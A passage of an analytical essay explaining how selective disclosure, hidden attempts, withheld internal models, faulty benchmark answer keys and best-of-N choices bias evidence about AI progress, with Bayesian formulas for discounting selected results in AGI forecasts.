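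Suppose five developers take the same test and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which. If all five stay silent, readers will assume each scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three then average 30, so the one with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes too. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score anyway.

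AI companies do face some of this pressure. Customers and investors compare models before they spend money, and they would be suspicious of a company that launched a coding model without any coding scores.

The argument breaks down when readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye studied this case in 1985, and *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes his set-up as a seller who may or may not have received private information about what is for sale. In the example above, suppose that each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and that the five scores are equally likely for those that did. A silent developer may now simply have no score, in which case the best guess is 50. Readers should rate it at about 41:

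(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.7 ≈ 41

A developer has a 0.5 chance of having no score and a 0.2 chance of having a score of 30 or 10, which average 20. Developers with 50 or more still publish. A developer with 30 now looks better by saying nothing, so unravelling stops before developers publish the bad results.

Benchmark tables often have missing scores, and readers can't tell from the table why they are missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The omission is probably innocent, since several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU. But the paper adds that developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or to position a product.

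Attempt counts are even harder to get developers to disclose. A developer can prove a good score by publishing it, but it cannot easily prove that it made only one attempt. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* identifies this as a common reason why unravelling fails, because the sender holds an unknown amount of evidence and cannot prove a lack of it. An honest developer therefore gains little by reporting that it tried once, because a dishonest one could say the same.

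*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. With voluntary nutrition labels, for example, makers of healthier products disclose, while makers of less healthy ones often don't. According to the paper, AI suppliers have the same opportunity. Competition probably makes it hard to hide a bad score on a test that everyone expects to see, but it does much less to reveal the discarded model variants or failed runs that a forecaster would need to know about to discount a best-of-*N* result.

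### What a single success can prove

Some results are existence proofs, which a forecaster can use without knowing how many attempts were made. For example, one genuine AI-written compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) would refute the hypothesis that current AI cannot write a working compiler, even if a thousand earlier attempts had failed.

This works only if the success is easy to confirm and very unlikely to be luck or copying. A model that guesses on a short multiple-choice test will eventually get a high score, but guessing will not produce a compiler in any realistic number of attempts. A new proof that a computer has checked is just as hard to dismiss. Copying is a more serious worry for software, since the internet is full of finished programs. Greenblatt says that no solution was available online for some of the demonstrations he relied on.

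Those demonstrations included a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude had written almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt also ran two very large software projects, each of which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AI completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and sometimes had to remind the AI of its priorities or tell it to keep going. The AI was therefore not fully autonomous, but with a capable person setting it up and occasionally stepping in, it did far more than he had expected.

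An existence proof shows only that the success rate is above zero. A model that succeeded once in an unknown number of attempts might succeed half the time or once in a thousand. The expected cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so if each attempt costs $100, a success costs $200 at a rate of 50% and $100,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

Someone also has to recognise the success among the failures. When software can check each attempt cheaply, a low success rate mostly means spending more on computing. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, a success rate of 0.1% means about a thousand hours of expert time per success, and hiring the expert to do the task would often be cheaper.

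Greenblatt accounted for cost by assuming that the AI's budget was about what a person would charge for the same work. On that basis, he tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon as of March 2026 was between a month and several years for easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, with a 90% time horizon of more like hours or days. Such an AI could sometimes finish a project that would take a person years, yet still fail more than a tenth of the time on tasks that would take a person a week.

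## The view that hidden evidence understates progress

Filters can also make AI look weaker than it is. Companies keep some of their best models to themselves, outside testers sometimes cut a model off before it has finished, and some benchmarks score correct answers as wrong. A forecaster who discounts good results but accepts bad ones without adjustment will underestimate the probability of AGI.

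*AI models are outperforming expectations*, by the AI education nonprofit CivAI, makes part of this case about METR's time-horizon trend. It notes that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their measured task length one to three months earlier than a seven-month doubling time predicted. It also points out that the measurements cover only publicly available models. If the companies had better systems in-house, those were further ahead of the predicted curve.

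### Unreleased models

Every model exists inside a company before anyone else can use it. Anthropic's Mythos gives a rough idea of how long this stage lasts. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in late March through Project Glasswing. By 12 June it had released Claude Fable 5, which Epoch describes as the public version of the Mythos model. The public waited up to eleven weeks longer than the partners. Anthropic's own staff had the model earlier still, so the gap between internal use and public release was probably at least three months.

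If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, an unreleased model that is 3 months ahead of the best public model has a time horizon about 1.3 times as long. A 6-month lead gives a factor of 1.8, and a one-year lead gives 3.3.

If the delay is steady, forecasters can correct for it by moving their forecasts earlier by the length of the delay. A three-month correction matters a lot for a forecast of AGI in 2027 but hardly at all for one in 2045. The same delay also hides more progress if progress speeds up. On Epoch's index, a six-month delay hides 7 points when the best models gain 14 points a year, and twice that if the rate doubles.

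The correction is appropriate for only some milestones. The Automated Coder is defined by what an AI company could do with its own systems, so the internal date is the right one. A forecast of when AI will change work in the rest of the economy should stay the same, because other firms can't use a model that its developer has kept private.

People who judge AI by open-weight models are looking at even older technology. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. They are presumably further behind the companies' internal models.

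AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about the pace of progress. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies. Such access lets evaluators publish conclusions based on some of the hidden evidence, though the supporting details can stay redacted, as in METR's later report on Anthropic.

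Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners while the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities was attracting much attention. Governments can also restrict access. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive, so even a released model can become temporarily unavailable to the public.

Commercial pressure mostly pushes companies to release models quickly. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that companies earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. A company might still accept the loss if the model were more valuable as a tool for its own research. Otherwise, it seems to have little reason to withhold a finished model for a year unless security or a government required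 it.

### Weak elicitation

A public model can also have abilities that a test fails to bring out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing power. When a tester does this badly, the score is too low, and readers usually can't tell.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, has had several difficulties of this kind. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. Each model may read and write only a limited number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and gets no credit if it runs out before submitting an answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the organization raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly hitting it. Some earlier failures therefore resulted from the limit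 and are little evidence of the models' mathematical ability.

Technical faults, also described on the same page, had less effect. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 attempts counted as wrong because its servers kept returning errors. Excluding them raises its score from 19% to 20%. Grok 4 lost eight attempts to similar faults, but it solved only one problem, so excluding them would raise its score from 2% to just 2.5%.

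The computing budget can matter much more on some tests than on others. In the results table of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.4 scored 27.1% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing on each answer, scored 38.0%. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the Pro version scored slightly lower, 82.0% against 83.0%. A tester with a small budget may therefore badly underrate a model's ability at hard mathematics but estimate its ability at professional tasks about correctly.

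Safety measures can produce the largest gaps between a model's measured and actual capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Fable 5 with Anthropic's safeguards in place, its accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The effect was small on Agents' Last Exam, where the safeguards sent some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 22.0% overall.

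According to the article, neither kind of score is fully satisfactory, because a test without the safeguards measures a model that the public can't use. That is a serious problem for customers, but an AGI forecaster should mostly use the higher score, since a safeguard only restricts access to an ability that the model still has.

### Tests made of questions that models failed

Some benchmarks are designed in a way that makes early scores understate models' ability. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam by asking experts for difficult questions, trying them on several leading models, and generally keeping only those the models got wrong. This is a sensible way to make a hard test.

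Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate questions on each run. It solves about 300 on the first run, and the designers throw those out. Its score on the remaining 700 is therefore 0%. If the same model is run again, it will solve about 210 of them, or 30%. The 0% understated its ability, and anyone who read the two scores as a trend would think it had made rapid progress when it hadn't improved at all.

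The example exaggerates the effect, because real questions aren't all equally hard for a model. Suppose instead that the model has a 60% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. It still averages 30% on the full set. After the first run, 200 of the easier questions and all 500 of the impossible ones remain. A second run solves about 120 of these 700, or 17%.

Real data suggest an even smaller rebound. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 problems, one in OpenAI's web app and one with Epoch's usual software. It solved six problems in each run, including four that it solved both times. On a test made of the 42 problems it failed in the first run, it would have scored 0% and then about 5%, because it solved two of them in the second. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, its expected second score would have been about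 13%. The numbers are small, but GPT-5 Pro seems to have solved some problems fairly reliably and to have had almost no chance on most of the others.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. A new model that is no better than the old ones will still appear to be a large improvement, because it has an ordinary chance of correctly answering questions that the old ones failed by definition. A forecaster can avoid most of this distortion by ignoring the first scores of the models used for filtering and measuring the trend only from later scores.

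### Faulty questions and the FrontierMath audit

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong keys, and the increase is larger when the models are better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models are always marked wrong on those. If the models solve 30% of the sound questions, 630 sound ones remain and 14% of the finished test is faulty. If they solve 70%, only 270 remain and the faulty share is 27%. This may partly explain why FutureHouse disputed so many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

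FrontierMath provides the clearest measurement of what such errors hide. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2, released on 12 June after human checking, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose for every model, while the rankings stayed similar.

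GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the old Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch's data, lists it at 19.5% on the new one. GPT-5.5 gained far more. OpenAI listed it at 35.4% in April, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put its new score at about 75%.

It makes sense that the stronger model gained more points. If 40% of problems are unsolvable as written, a model that can solve 20% of sound problems scores 12%, and one that can solve 90% scores 54%. The first loses 8 points and the second loses 36. As models improve, their scores on a faulty test flatten out below 60%, and forecasters may mistake this for a limit on the technology. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the day, which had solved 57% of it at least once, according to the listing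 in its *AI in math*. The errors probably put much of the remainder out of reach.

But the corrections don't seem to explain all of GPT-5.5's rise. Its old score amounts to 17 of 48 problems. The audit corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private ones. Even if all 17 problems it had solved were sound and it then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. The rest of the rise probably came from different settings or luck. The Decoder says Epoch ran the new tests at maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI's figure may come from a different set-up. The gain for GPT-5 Pro is smaller but easier to trust, because Epoch ran both tests itself.

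Results on the old version of FrontierMath show little sign that leaked questions explain the high scores, which some readers may suspect because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

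Later scores suggest that the audit worked. According to LLM Reference, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 100% on the new Tier 4 by the end of September, which would hardly have been possible if many answer keys were still wrong. But now that a model has a perfect score, the test can't measure any further progress. Epoch had announced a separate benchmark of open problems, FrontierMath Erdős, on 1 September.

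The correction can also mislead a forecaster who compares old scores with new ones. Going from GPT-5.5's old score of 35% to Fable 5's new score of 88% looks like a gain of 53 points, but the gap is about 13 points when both models are scored on the corrected version. As with the test made of failed questions, a low first score understates ability and makes the later rise look faster than it was.

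### Failures that people choose to share

Sceptics also select evidence. In 2024, screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" spread widely, and similar mistakes have circulated since, but people rarely share screenshots of chatbots answering such questions correctly.

Suppose a model gets one simple question in 10,000 wrong, and people ask it 100 million such questions. It will make about 10,000 mistakes, and the funniest will reach millions of readers. A model ten times as reliable would still make about 1,000. A viral failure is therefore almost equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same calculation applies to a developer who can always find some success to show.

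People also often test an older or cheaper model than the best available, and the differences are large. In LLM Reference's list of Tier 4 scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scored 22% in September 2026, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% that same month. GPT-5 Pro, which had been among the best models a year earlier, is listed at 19.5%. Within a single generation of OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna scored 56% and GPT-6 Astra 98%. Someone who honestly reports how a weaker model did on a hard problem may still give readers a badly outdated idea of what AI can do.

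A failure deserves more weight when the person reporting it names the model and its settings and repeats the question. If the best available model fails 20 times out of 20, its success rate on that question is probably below 14%. Such a weakness matters to AGI forecasts, especially if it appears across a whole type of work. A single failure from an unnamed chatbot shows only that its success rate is below 100%.

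### Checking claims of hidden ability

One objection is that anyone can claim that better models exist in secret. If forecasters treat weak public results as a sign of withholding and strong ones as progress, no result could lower their forecast. But many of these claims can be tested once a company releases the model or a tester fixes the test, and the record so far is mixed.

The FrontierMath audit confirmed that the old test had understated ability. GPT-5 Pro, an existing model, scored higher after Epoch repaired the questions.

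Mythos partly confirms this view. Its public version, Fable 5, took first place on FrontierMath, so the model Anthropic had shared only with partners was probably ahead of what the public could use. The evidence for the claims about its cyber abilities is more mixed. Epoch's count of serious software vulnerabilities rose sharply around the time the partners got access, but when Timothée Chauvin and Epoch researchers reviewed the public evidence, they could not tell whether Mythos was ahead of the existing trend at discovering vulnerabilities. They did find a big jump in its ability to exploit them.

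OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, from an unreleased experimental model, is weaker support for this view than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had managed. Because no problem was of intermediate difficulty, a model slightly better than existing ones would have got the same score as a far better one. Later releases were much stronger at mathematics, but we can't tell from them how far ahead that model was in July 2025.

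In one case, users of the public version of o3-mini couldn't get close to the 32% OpenAI had reported for the model on FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes most of the difference to OpenAI having tested its best internal version. Epoch also mentions that OpenAI may have used better tools, more compute or a different selection of problems. Anyone who had expected that score from the public o3-mini was wrong, although public models did reach that level within a year, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 38% in Epoch's own test in late 2025.

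These cases favour a small correction for hidden ability, usually of a few months. Outsiders can check a company's claim if it names a test and a score, so such a claim deserves more weight than a remark that much better models are on the way. Even the confirmed claims are a selected sample, since a company can quietly drop a disappointing internal model, and then nobody outside will compare it with what staff had said.

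## How much to discount a selected result

People who hold any of the three views can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a selected result should move a forecast. They first need to estimate how many attempts the developer made, how often it could present a failure as a success, and how often it withholds a success. Sceptics think the first two numbers are high, while people who think the record understates progress think the third is high. Those who trust the trend mostly assume that none of the three has changed much from year to year.

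### Undisclosed attempts

In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of doing a hard task if AGI was near and a 2% chance if it was far, so a success on one pre-announced attempt had a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose instead that the developer makes *n* independent attempts in private and announces a success if it gets at least one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of an announcement is

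1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The likelihood ratio is this quantity for *p* = 20% divided by the same quantity for *p* = 2%.

| Attempts | Chance of an announcement if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | A 10% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% | 7.0 | 44% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 4.9 | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |
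| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.2 | 11% |

By 50 attempts, at least one success is almost certain if AGI is near, so further attempts mainly raise the chance of a lucky success if AGI is far. A quick upper limit on the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance of seeing the announcement if AGI is far. A forecaster who thinks there was a 64% chance of hearing about some such success even if AGI is far should use a ratio of at most 1.6.

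*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same formula to medical research, with *n* independent teams in place of *n* attempts. In its example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. A study has a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so one positive result makes a link about 12 times as probable as before. If ten teams run similar studies and the reader hears only that one found a link, the formula gives a factor of about 2.5. The article prints 1.5, which doesn't follow from its own formula. Ioannidis also expected findings to be less reliable when researchers use methods that are still experimental, such as artificial intelligence in 2005, and report only the best results.

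Deciding what counts as an attempt takes some judgement. If a model either can or can't do a particular task, 50 runs on that task are little different from one, and the ratio stays close to 10. GPT-5 Pro solved four of the same problems in both of its FrontierMath runs, which suggests that repeated attempts at one problem often have the same outcome. Fifty attempts at 50 different problems fit the formula better. If some problems are harder than others, the forecaster multiplies their separate chances of failure.

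Attempts at easier tasks don't count toward the total. Suppose the developer tried one hard task and 49 easy ones, and would have led with the hard one whenever the model succeeded at it. The chance of that announcement is still 20% or 2%, so the ratio is still 10. Attempts by other companies count if the forecaster would have heard about their successes in the same way, so ten companies that try five times each make 50 attempts.

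Some results remain strong evidence after allowing for any plausible number of hidden attempts, because *n* attempts can divide a likelihood ratio by at most *n*. If a model has a 20% chance of doing a task when AGI is near and a one-in-a-million chance when it is far, one success in a single attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 200,000, and at least one success in 50 attempts still gives about 20,000. The forecaster should then worry more about whether the result is wrong, staged or copied than about hidden attempts.

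Ioannidis has a separate term, *u*, for the share of failed analyses that researchers present as findings anyway. Suppose the AI developer makes only one attempt but has a 10% chance of passing off a failure as a success, perhaps by editing a video or defining the task loosely. The chance of an announcement is then 28% if AGI is near and 11.8% if it is far, a ratio of 2.4. It would take about 27 hidden attempts to lower the ratio as much.

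With this term in the model, the ratio can never exceed 1/*u*, or 10 here, even if the AI always succeeds when AGI is near and never does when it is far. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that under Ioannidis's model, no study, not even a meta-analysis, can provide more than modest evidence. Their objection also applies to AI. A 10% chance of a staged success may be about right for a promotional video, but it is far too high for a computer-checked proof.

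### When nobody knows the number of attempts

Developers rarely disclose *n*. A forecaster who thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 50 might average the two ratios, 10 and 1.6, and use 5.8. That is a mistake, because a developer that tried 50 times was much more likely to have a success to announce. The forecaster should average the chances of an announcement under each hypothesis and only then divide. The halves cancel, leaving

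(20% + 100%) / (2% + 64%) ≈ 1.8

The forecast rises from 10% to 17%. The forecaster should also now think it about 95% likely that the developer made 50 attempts.

Trust in the developer helps less than one might expect. A forecaster who is 90% sure that there was only one attempt, and assumes 50 attempts otherwise, gets a ratio of 3.4. At 99%, the ratio is about 8. A good reputation might justify 90%, but a forecaster would probably want a public commitment made before the attempt to reach 99%.

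### Silence and weak results

If a forecaster knows that a developer has made attempts, hearing nothing is also evidence. Suppose a developer has made 50 attempts and would announce any success. The chance of silence is about 1 in 70,000 if AGI is near and 36% if it is far. Silence is therefore about 25,000 times more likely if AGI is far, and the forecast should drop almost to zero. As with a single attempt, the expected change in the forecast is zero. A forecaster at 10% has a 67% chance of hearing about a success and moving to 15%, and a 33% chance of hearing nothing and moving almost to zero.

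An update that large is unjustified in practice, because it assumes the developer never keeps a success private. If the developer keeps 10% of its successes private, silence lowers the forecast only from 10% to 2.5%. If it keeps half of them private, the forecast falls to 7.5%. A 50% chance that the developer never tried the task has the same effect.

People who think public evidence understates progress because some results are hidden therefore have a strong case against reading much into silence. Their case is stronger if companies are more likely to withhold results when AGI is near, perhaps because the systems are dangerous or too valuable to share. Suppose companies withhold half of their successes if AGI is near and a tenth if it is far. After 50 attempts, the chance of an announcement is 50% if AGI is near and 57% if it is far, so an announcement is slight evidence that AGI is far.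 A difference this large in withholding rates seems unlikely given the commercial pressure to release models, but withholding can reverse the direction of an update.

A developer can also announce a success that ought to lower the forecast. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* recommends asking whether evidence is stronger or weaker than expected from its source. Suppose the developer lists every success from its 50 attempts, and the list has exactly one. About ten successes would be expected if AGI is near and about one if it is far, so the list favours "far" by about 2,000 to 1. If the developer had instead picked one success to show, the same success would have raised the forecast slightly.

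### The best of *N* variants

Many published results are scores, and the developer may have chosen the highest from several versions of a model. Suppose *N* variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will then be too high, on average, by *c* standard deviations, where

*c* = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*. The result is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for the 27 that Meta tested before Llama 4, and 2.5 for 100. It grows slowly with *N*, so a rough guess at *N* is usually good enough.

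If a model's true success rate on some kind of task is 79%, its score on a 500-task benchmark has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 3.6 points too high if their errors were independent. The real excess is probably smaller, because variants tested on the same tasks tend to fail the same ones.

If the developer discloses *N*, the best score can be more informative than a single variant's score. The highest of 27 scores varies by chance only about half as much as one score does, so subtracting two standard deviations from it gives the forecaster a more precise estimate of how good the variants are.

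The correction shrinks if some variants really are better than others. Let σ be the standard deviation of the chance errors and τ the standard deviation of the true differences. On average, the highest score exceeds the variants' average ability by *c*√(σ² + τ²), and the share of this lead that comes from luck is σ²/(σ² + τ²). With 27 identical variants and a σ of 10 points, the average lead is 20 points, all from luck. If τ is also 10 points, the lead is 28 points and half of it comes from luck. If τ is 30 points, the lead is 63 points and about 6 points of it come from luck.

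Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found the same pattern in simulations of decision-making. The chosen option fell short of its estimate by less when the true values of the options were further apart.

Much of the dispute over Chatbot Arena is about the sizes of σ and τ, and both sides' estimates could be right. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests. That estimate covers only luck, because the operators' technical note describes a simulation of identical models, and it implies chance errors (σ) of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues simulated a 50-point gain from 20 variants, which implies a total spread of about 27 points. Most of that spread would have to be real differences between variants (τ).

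Cohere's live test is consistent with both. Its two identical models differed only by chance. The two different versions of its larger model were 38 points apart, with margins of error of 18 to 29 points, and voters probably did like one somewhat more than the other.

Luck inflates the top score on a typical leaderboard by a fairly small amount. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing a random sample of each benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. They recorded how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and scaled the excess to the full number of tasks. They estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high, and the two largest figures came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check the method, they chose winners using half of each benchmark's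 tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' first scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and correcting for the estimated inflation reduced this to 0.73.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two leading systems were tied at 79.2%, and luck contributed an estimated 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A single new record on such a test should hardly move a forecast, but 0.9 points of luck cannot explain the 13 increases combined.

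Luck inflates the winner's score most when the leading models are close. In a simulated example from the same paper, two models take a 500-task test. If their true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score is about 1.25 points too high on average. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the excess is less than 0.01 points. These corrections cover only the models on the leaderboard, so they leave out any variants that developers discarded privately.

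Scoring the selected result again on questions that played no part in the choice removes the luck, even if *N* is unknown. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for developers who tune their prompts on benchmark questions. After tuning, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a fresh set of questions. The developer uses one part of the set to weigh the candidates and the other to score them, then repeats this with many different splits. In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

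### Publication-bias models

Research journals do publish some failures, so a reader needs to know how much likelier a success is to appear. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, model this by giving each possible result *x* its own chance of publication, *p*(*x*). A reader comparing two hypotheses is looking at the same *x* under both, so *p*(*x*) cancels. What remains is the overall chance of publication under each hypothesis:

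ratio for a published result = ordinary ratio × (chance of publication if AGI is far / chance of publication if AGI is near)

Suppose many teams each attempt the hard task once, and publish every success but only one failure in thirty. An attempt then has a 22.7% chance of being published if AGI is near and a 5.3% chance if it is far. This lowers the ratio for a published success from 10 to about 2.3. If teams never published failures, the ratio would be 1, because every published result would be a success whether AGI was near or far.

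Andrews and Kasy found that in laboratory experiments in economics, results that were not statistically significant were about 3% as likely to be published as significant ones. When they corrected the published results of 18 experiments for this bias, 12 of the confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before. The bias can also favour null results. In research on mass deworming and children's weight, studies that found no significant effect seemed more likely to enter the published review, though that estimate was very uncertain.

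Andrews and Kasy describe two sources of data for estimating *p*(*x*) in such a model. One is a systematic set of replications, in which researchers repeat every study in some category and publish whatever they find. If the originals and replications have equal sample sizes and there is no publication bias, a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse, so any imbalance measures the bias. The other source is a large collection of studies with different margins of error. If a study's size is unrelated to the true effect, then without publication bias, less precise studies should give the same results with more scatter. A shortage of insignificant results among them is therefore evidence of bias.

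AI announcements rarely provide the data needed to estimate publication rates. Outsiders usually choose which claims to check, and they may not have the developer's settings or even the same model. Announcements also report scores on many different scales, often without margins of error. Benchmarks of research-level problems tend to be both small and hard, so test size isn't independent of difficulty. A developer's threshold for publication is often the current record, which keeps rising, whereas the usual threshold for statistical significance stays fixed. A forecaster can still use the formula, but has to guess the publication rates and should try several values.

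Whether hidden failures matter depends on the question. In a supplement, Andrews and Kasy consider a reader who already knows how true effects vary across all studies, published or not. If each study measures its own unrelated quantity, the hidden studies contain no information about the published one, and the reader can update as though there had been no selection. If all the studies measure the same quantity, selection changes how the reader should update. A customer judging one product may be close to the first case, as long as they allow for ordinary luck in its score. An AGI forecaster is in the second, because every hidden failure is evidence about how near AGI is.

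### Several reports from one filter

A forecaster may multiply the likelihood ratios from several reports only if the reports are independent of each other, whether we assume AGI is near or far. Ten news articles about one announcement are not independent in this sense, and ten genuine successes may not be either.

Suppose a developer makes 500 attempts at various hard tasks and publishes ten successes. A forecaster should assess the ten together, because the developer picked them all from one pool. If AGI is far, the developer can expect about ten lucky successes in 500 attempts and has a 54% chance of getting at least ten. If AGI is near, the developer is practically certain to get at least ten. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is about 1.8, which raises a 10% forecast to 17%. If the forecaster instead treated each success as selected from a separate set of 50 attempts, each would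 have a ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying the ten ratios would give about 93 and raise the same forecast to 91%, which is far too high.

Forecasters can avoid this mistake by grouping all the reports that came through the same filter. For each group, they estimate how likely the filter was to let through at least this much evidence if AGI is near, and how likely if it is far. They then calculate one ratio of these probabilities per group and multiply only between groups.

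For reports that partly overlap, the forecaster can estimate the logarithm of the combined ratio by adding the logarithms of the separate ratios and dividing by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of reports and *r* is the correlation between their errors. This is exact for equally precise measurements with normal, equally correlated errors, and a rule of thumb otherwise. Ten reports with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024 if they are independent, about 3.5 if the correlation is 0.5, and 2 if it is 1.

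A report that came through a different filter usually adds more than another report that came through the same one. In his essay on filtered evidence, Yudkowsky gives the example of courts, where each piece of evidence helps one side or the other, so someone has a motive to present it. In AI, if a critic searches hard for a serious failure and finds none, that result may add more than the developer's eleventh demonstration.

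Replication is better still if the result will be published whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a developer announces a success from 50 hidden attempts at the hard task, and an outside group then repeats the task once. If the group's attempt is independent, a success raises the forecast from 15% to 64%, and a failure lowers it to about 12%. Selected findings can do badly when others repeat them. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and diseases held up consistently across three or more studies.

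### Setting the size of the update

To apply all this to a new announcement, a forecaster can work through five steps:

1. Write down the filter in a sentence, including what the developer would have published if the result had been different. For example: "The company tries many hard problems and announces whichever ones it solves."
2. Estimate the chance of success on one attempt if AGI is near and if it is far. If the two are equal, the result is no evidence about AGI, however impressive it is.
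3. Choose a low and a high value for *n*, counting only independent attempts that would have led to an equally impressive announcement.
4. Calculate the likelihood ratio at both ends, allowing for the chance that the success is staged, copied or mistaken. For a best-of-*N* score, subtract the expected luck at both ends first.
5. Multiply the prior odds by each ratio to get a range for the new forecast.

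With the 20% and 2% chances from before and no risk of a false success, the ratio falls from 7.0 at 5 attempts to 1.6 at 50, so a 10% forecast rises to between 15% and 44%. A forecaster who needs a single number and finds 5 and 50 attempts equally plausible should average the chances of an announcement, as before. This gives a ratio of 2.3 and a forecast of 20%, much closer to the low end. When the range is this wide, learning the number of attempts can matter more than any further detail about the success.

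The discount should be near zero if the developer committed to one attempt and to publishing the outcome, or if it disclosed every attempt and the forecaster uses the whole record. The discount should also be very small if outsiders can check the result and, if AGI were far off, even thousands of attempts would almost never have produced it.

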